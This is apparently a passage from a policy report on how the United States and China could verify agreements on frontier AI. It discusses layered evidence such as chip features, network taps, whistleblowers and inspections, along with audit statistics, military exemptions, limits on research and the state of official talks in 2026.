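*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum in November, has authors from the United States, China and elsewhere. Drawing on lessons from past cooperation, it explores how far the two countries could work together on verification, and then how general goals could become concrete claims that someone can check. Such a claim would be "this model took the agreed test before release" rather than "our models are safe".

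They also discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Of the methods already described, METR's work inside Anthropic would probably count as oversight, a zero-knowledge proof as proof, and a recorder on a data centre's cables as infrastructure. Each approach would require a different kind of disclosure. Oversight would require the Prover to let people in, proof would require it to release only a proof, and infrastructure would require it to accept equipment in its building.

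Shih and colleagues also consider how the two countries could do research on verification that both would trust. They caution that the methods vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries accept will take more research and testing, as well as talks with the authorities and companies concerned. Their paper is the work of scholars and does not commit either government, but it shows that people from both countries can discuss verification in the same terms. Dong similarly argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a Tsinghua University publication, for tamper-evident records of what models do and for cryptographic proofs that reveal neither weights nor data.

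### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues ask how the methods might work together. They propose six layers of evidence:

- security features in the AI chips
- taps on the network cables between chips
- sensors that measure physical quantities such as power use
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence services

Inspectors can use sensors such as power meters to estimate how much computation a data centre did in a month, then check whether the declared jobs add up to that amount. Whistleblowers, interviews and spies can also help find sites that the Prover never declared.

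Baker and colleagues think each layer could verify compliance on its own if fully developed. But they also think a Prover will probably be able to get around the three technical layers until researchers solve a long list of problems. The other three layers need little new technology, but their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

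One might hope that several independent layers would let each reveal less. A Verifier that makes about 3,000 random checks has a 95% chance of catching a Prover that misreports 0.1% of its computations. Three independent layers can reach the same level with 1,000 checks each, because each then has a 63% chance of catching the Prover and

1 − (1 − 0.63)³ ≈ 0.95.

Each layer receives a third as many records, but the total is still 3,000, so the Prover reveals no less overall. The benefit is that if the Prover finds a way to fool one layer completely, the other two still have an 86% chance of catching it, whereas a Verifier with a single layer would have no chance.

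Adding verification layers makes cheating harder to hide but leaks more likely, because cheating goes unnoticed only if every layer misses it, while a secret is lost if any layer leaks. If each of six independent layers had a 2% chance a year of leaking something serious, there would be an 11% chance that at least one did. A rival could also combine several outputs that are harmless on their own into something harmful. The parties could limit this risk by bringing the evidence together in an audit facility that releases only one verdict, but the layers would then all depend on that facility and no longer be independent.

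It is harder to limit what the layers that rely on people reveal. A tap can be set to send only hashes, but a whistleblower may know far more than the violation, and the Prover can't control what a rival's spies collect. Interviews and whistleblowing can also fail together, because a small, loyal team would defeat both. For a state that worries about both cheating and theft, a few layers that fail for different reasons are probably better than all six.

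### When a mismatch might be a fault

More layers also produce more false alarms. Suppose an honest Prover's equipment corrupts one record in 10,000, and each audit checks 3,200 records. The honest Prover will average 0.32 mismatches per audit, while a Prover with the same equipment that also misreports 0.1% of its computations will average 3.52. The parties have to decide how many mismatches should start an investigation.

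| Mismatches that start an investigation | Chance for an honest Prover | Chance for a cheating Prover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 or more | 27% | 97% |
| 2 or more | 4% | 87% |
| 3 or more | 0.4% | 68% |

With monthly audits, the strictest rule would trigger about three investigations of an honest Prover a year. That is tolerable only if the first steps of an investigation reveal very little.

The first step could be to ask for an earlier backup copy, which should still match the hash if a memory error changed one bit of the stored record. The audit facility could then look for a pattern. Faults tend to occur on a particular machine and affect all kinds of records, whereas lies are more likely to involve particular jobs or hours. A Prover might damage a machine to explain away a forbidden job, so the facility should also examine other records from the same machine and hours. After that, engineers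 from both parties could replace the suspect part with a spare and take the original apart. Up to this point, the Verifier learns only whether each test resolved the doubt.

Human inspectors are needed when the records don't contain the answer. Software in the audit facility can't find an undeclared cable behind a wall or question a technician about who opened a cabinet. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes a precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Any member may demand an inspection of any site in another member state at short notice, and the other state may not refuse. No member has ever used this right. Members may have had no serious suspicions, but they may also have been reluctant to accuse one another, so an AI agreement should not rely on human inspection as its only response to an alarm.

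A Prover might still turn the inspectors away. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could define this as a procedural violation, so the parties would not have to decide whether the Prover was hiding a forbidden run or guarding an unrelated secret. Daley recommends graduated consequences, such as stricter inspections or a suspension of access to each other's markets. This seems wiser than making the end of the agreement the only punishment, since neither party would want to impose that over a doubtful case.

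### Late checks and military exemptions

Delaying a check is one of the simplest ways to protect a secret, because most information loses value with age. But delay also makes the check less useful as a warning. If a forbidden training run takes 90 days and auditors open the records six months after it starts, they find the violation three months after the model is finished. Daley points out that the Prover may have copied the model by then.

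The parties could set different delays for different kinds of evidence. Each day, the Prover might send hashes of its records and the number of chips in use, which reveal little about the work, and let auditors open the records months later. If many chips were suddenly unaccounted for, the Verifier could ask for an earlier audit. A late audit can still deter a covert adversary, but not a state that would accept any penalty to have the model.

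Either government is likely to ask for an exemption for military systems. A general exemption would be the obvious place to hide a forbidden run. An exemption for a fixed number of chips is easier to judge. If each state could keep 5,000 H100s outside the system, those chips could perform about 6 × 10²⁵ operations a year at 40% of full speed. They would need 16 years to reach a threshold of 10²⁷ operations, which makes the exemption fairly safe, but only two months to reach a threshold of 10²⁵.

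The Verifier would still have to confirm that there were only 5,000 exempt chips. Engineers could count them before the Prover took them away, as with the sealed containers that Harack and colleagues propose for military sites. Even if those containers were limited to running finished models, a military could gain new abilities without any training run to declare, because a model can sometimes solve harder problems when it has more computing time for each answer.

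### Checking what researchers do

NIPP also objects to thresholds more broadly, calling it a category error to treat AI as a kind of weapon that treaties can count and cap, because AI is a general-purpose capability. The objection is weaker against a duty to declare large training runs, since chips and runs can be counted even if capability can't. But it becomes stronger as training methods improve. If researchers halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, then after three years a run at one eighth of the threshold could produce an ability that once required a run at the threshold.

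The parties could keep lowering the threshold, or they could restrict the research that makes training more efficient. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts a treaty that takes the second approach, under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit both the scale of training and dangerous AI research. In a June 2026 paper, Scher uses this draft to examine how governments could verify the limits on research, but does not decide which research to ban.

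Much of the evidence would come from very small experiments. Scher cites a study of the methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had worked out about half of the new methods with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Satellites can reliably find data centres with roughly 10,000 such chips, but Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of eight. Researchers often need larger experiments to see whether an idea still works at scale, and those are easier to detect.

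The Verifier would have to watch people as well as machines. Scher estimates that the relevant researchers number in the tens of thousands. His 28 methods include rewards for whistleblowers, interviews, lie detectors, sting operations and searches approved by an international judge. Inspectors could work full-time inside AI companies, as federal inspectors have done at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. Researchers might have to use monitored computers, or work in secure rooms without their own phones.

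These methods reveal much more than a network tap does, because the Verifier has to hear a conversation to check it and cannot use a hash instead. An inspector who reads laboratory notes to find forbidden ideas also learns the permitted ones, which may be worth as much to a rival. Scher suggests letting software review code and experiments and involving people only when it finds something suspicious. But inspectors would have to be sure that the software had reviewed all the code and that nobody had tricked it.

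The risk to the researchers themselves is just as serious. Scher warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. He suggests that officials from a researcher's own country oversee interviews to prevent misconduct, but a researcher is unlikely to admit to a secret government project in front of those officials. His paper also mentions asylum for whistleblowers and their families, which would probably protect such a researcher better.

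Automating research could make limits on it harder to verify, even though monitoring an AI system raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring a person. Once AI systems can do most of the research, a secret project needs only chips and a copy of a capable model, and there may be no employee willing to report it. Scher considers unknown data centres the most difficult problem. Limits on research would therefore require the most intrusive checks of any rule considered here and still provide weak assurance, which is a good reason to start with rules on large training runs.

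### The official talks

The two governments have not publicly begun to negotiate any of this. China announced a dialogue on AI after the Beijing summit of May 2026, but Washington had not issued a matching statement by the time the Asia Society published *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. In September, during Xi Jinping's visit to the White House, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, with the next exchange due by November. The two governments also agreed on a channel for reporting serious AI incidents.

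War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classes both arrangements as confidence-building measures and notes that neither includes verification or enforcement. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent said in a speech reported on 11 November that he also expected the two countries to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release.

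Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. According to the Chinese state news agency's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said AI should remain under human control, but the quoted words don't mention military decisions.

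The understanding has no known means of verification. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, wrote on 28 November that neither government had explained how it would work. It would also be very hard to check. A log could show that an officer had approved an attack, but not whether the officer had considered it or simply accepted the computer's advice. Such logs would also be records of military command, which are among the most secret records.

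Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI after the trip. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he gave no details of what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them. At the start of December, the two governments had a dialogue, a planned warning channel and an unwritten understanding, but had published no rule that a Verifier could check.

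The warning channel may also fail in a crisis. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel, a former American diplomat, recalls that the US defence secretary tried to call his Chinese counterpart over a special telephone link during the 2023 spy balloon incident, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. Kimmel also describes China as hesitant to offer the transparency that arms control requires.

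The dialogue could still be used to develop verification measures, as the American think tank IFP recommends. Daley suggests that laboratories, chip makers and independent scientists start with national or unofficial exercises. These exercises would test what a system can detect, what it leaks and how soon it gives a warning. The first one could use invented records and a public model, so neither government would have to open a real data centre.
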